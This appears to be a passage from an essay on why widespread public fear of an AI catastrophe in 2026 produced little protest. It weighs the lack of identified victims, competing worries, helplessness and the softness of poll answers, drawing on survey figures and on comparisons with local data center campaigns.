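Many data center opponents were trying to stop something that hadn't been built, but their campaigns still had victims. A family living next to a proposed site knows that the noise and traffic will affect them, so by Small and Loewenstein's definition they are identified victims of a harm that hasn't arrived. Nobody is in that position with an AI catastrophe, because the whole world shares the risk and anyone can hope it won't happen, so the data center campaigns don't show that a campaign can do without victims.

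### Why so little action followed

A lack of victims is one possible reason that concern produced so little action, and at least three others fit the evidence.

Competing worries clearly matter. EconoTimes cites an estimate by KFF, a health research group, that people with subsidized insurance would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan in 2026, because a tax credit had expired. People facing a bill like that every month can put off even a sincere fear of extinction. But competing worries can't be the whole explanation, because concern about the state of democracy faced the same ones and fared far better.

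Helplessness seems at least as important. After Coxon's post, *Fortune*'s reporter wrote that such warnings leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". In the election, people who wanted AI development slowed down often couldn't tell which candidate to vote for. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In towns with a data center on the ballot, by contrast, voters had two options and a deadline, much as Leventhal's students had a map to the clinic.

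Poll answers about extinction may also not reflect firm opinions. Taken literally, the 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity are about 45 million adults. If one in a thousand of them had marched, the crowd would have been 45,000. But the question set no deadline, so a respondent could have had the year 2500 in mind. YouGov's question is also ambiguous, since people can be concerned about a possibility because it seems likely or because it would be terrible. The share who thought AI likely to end humanity was 53% in one survey in October 2025 and 27% in another the following June. The first sampled all adults and the second registered voters, but such a large difference within eight months probably means that many respondents had no firm opinion and reacted to the wording.

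Loosely held survey answers can still be useful. Few voters have firm opinions on most policies before politicians start to argue about them, and a legislator who learns that 86% of the public supports independent safety standards, even if they slow development, has less to fear from voting for them. But such answers are a poor guide to how many people will turn up.

It is also too early to rule out a movement. The first global school strike took place seven months after Greta Thunberg began her protest, and AI campaigners were not obviously behind that pace three months after Coxon resigned.

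The lack of victims probably explains little of what happened to public concern, which was high without them and could have changed for many other reasons. It may explain more of the low turnout, partly indirectly. People with AIDS could tell officials exactly which drug they needed and couldn't drop the subject when news coverage faded, so they had the specific demand and persistence that frightened newspaper readers lacked in 2026. Organizers who haven't been harmed can supply some of both, but the message tests that ranked extinction below jobs and children suggest they would still find it harder to recruit.

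A state ballot measure requiring independent tests of the most powerful models would distinguish between these explanations better than another poll. If people who say they fear for human survival voted for it as readily as their neighbors voted against data centers, then they mainly lacked a way to act in 2026. If they ignored it, or changed their minds after a few weeks of industry advertising, then the 73% figure was never good evidence that people would act.
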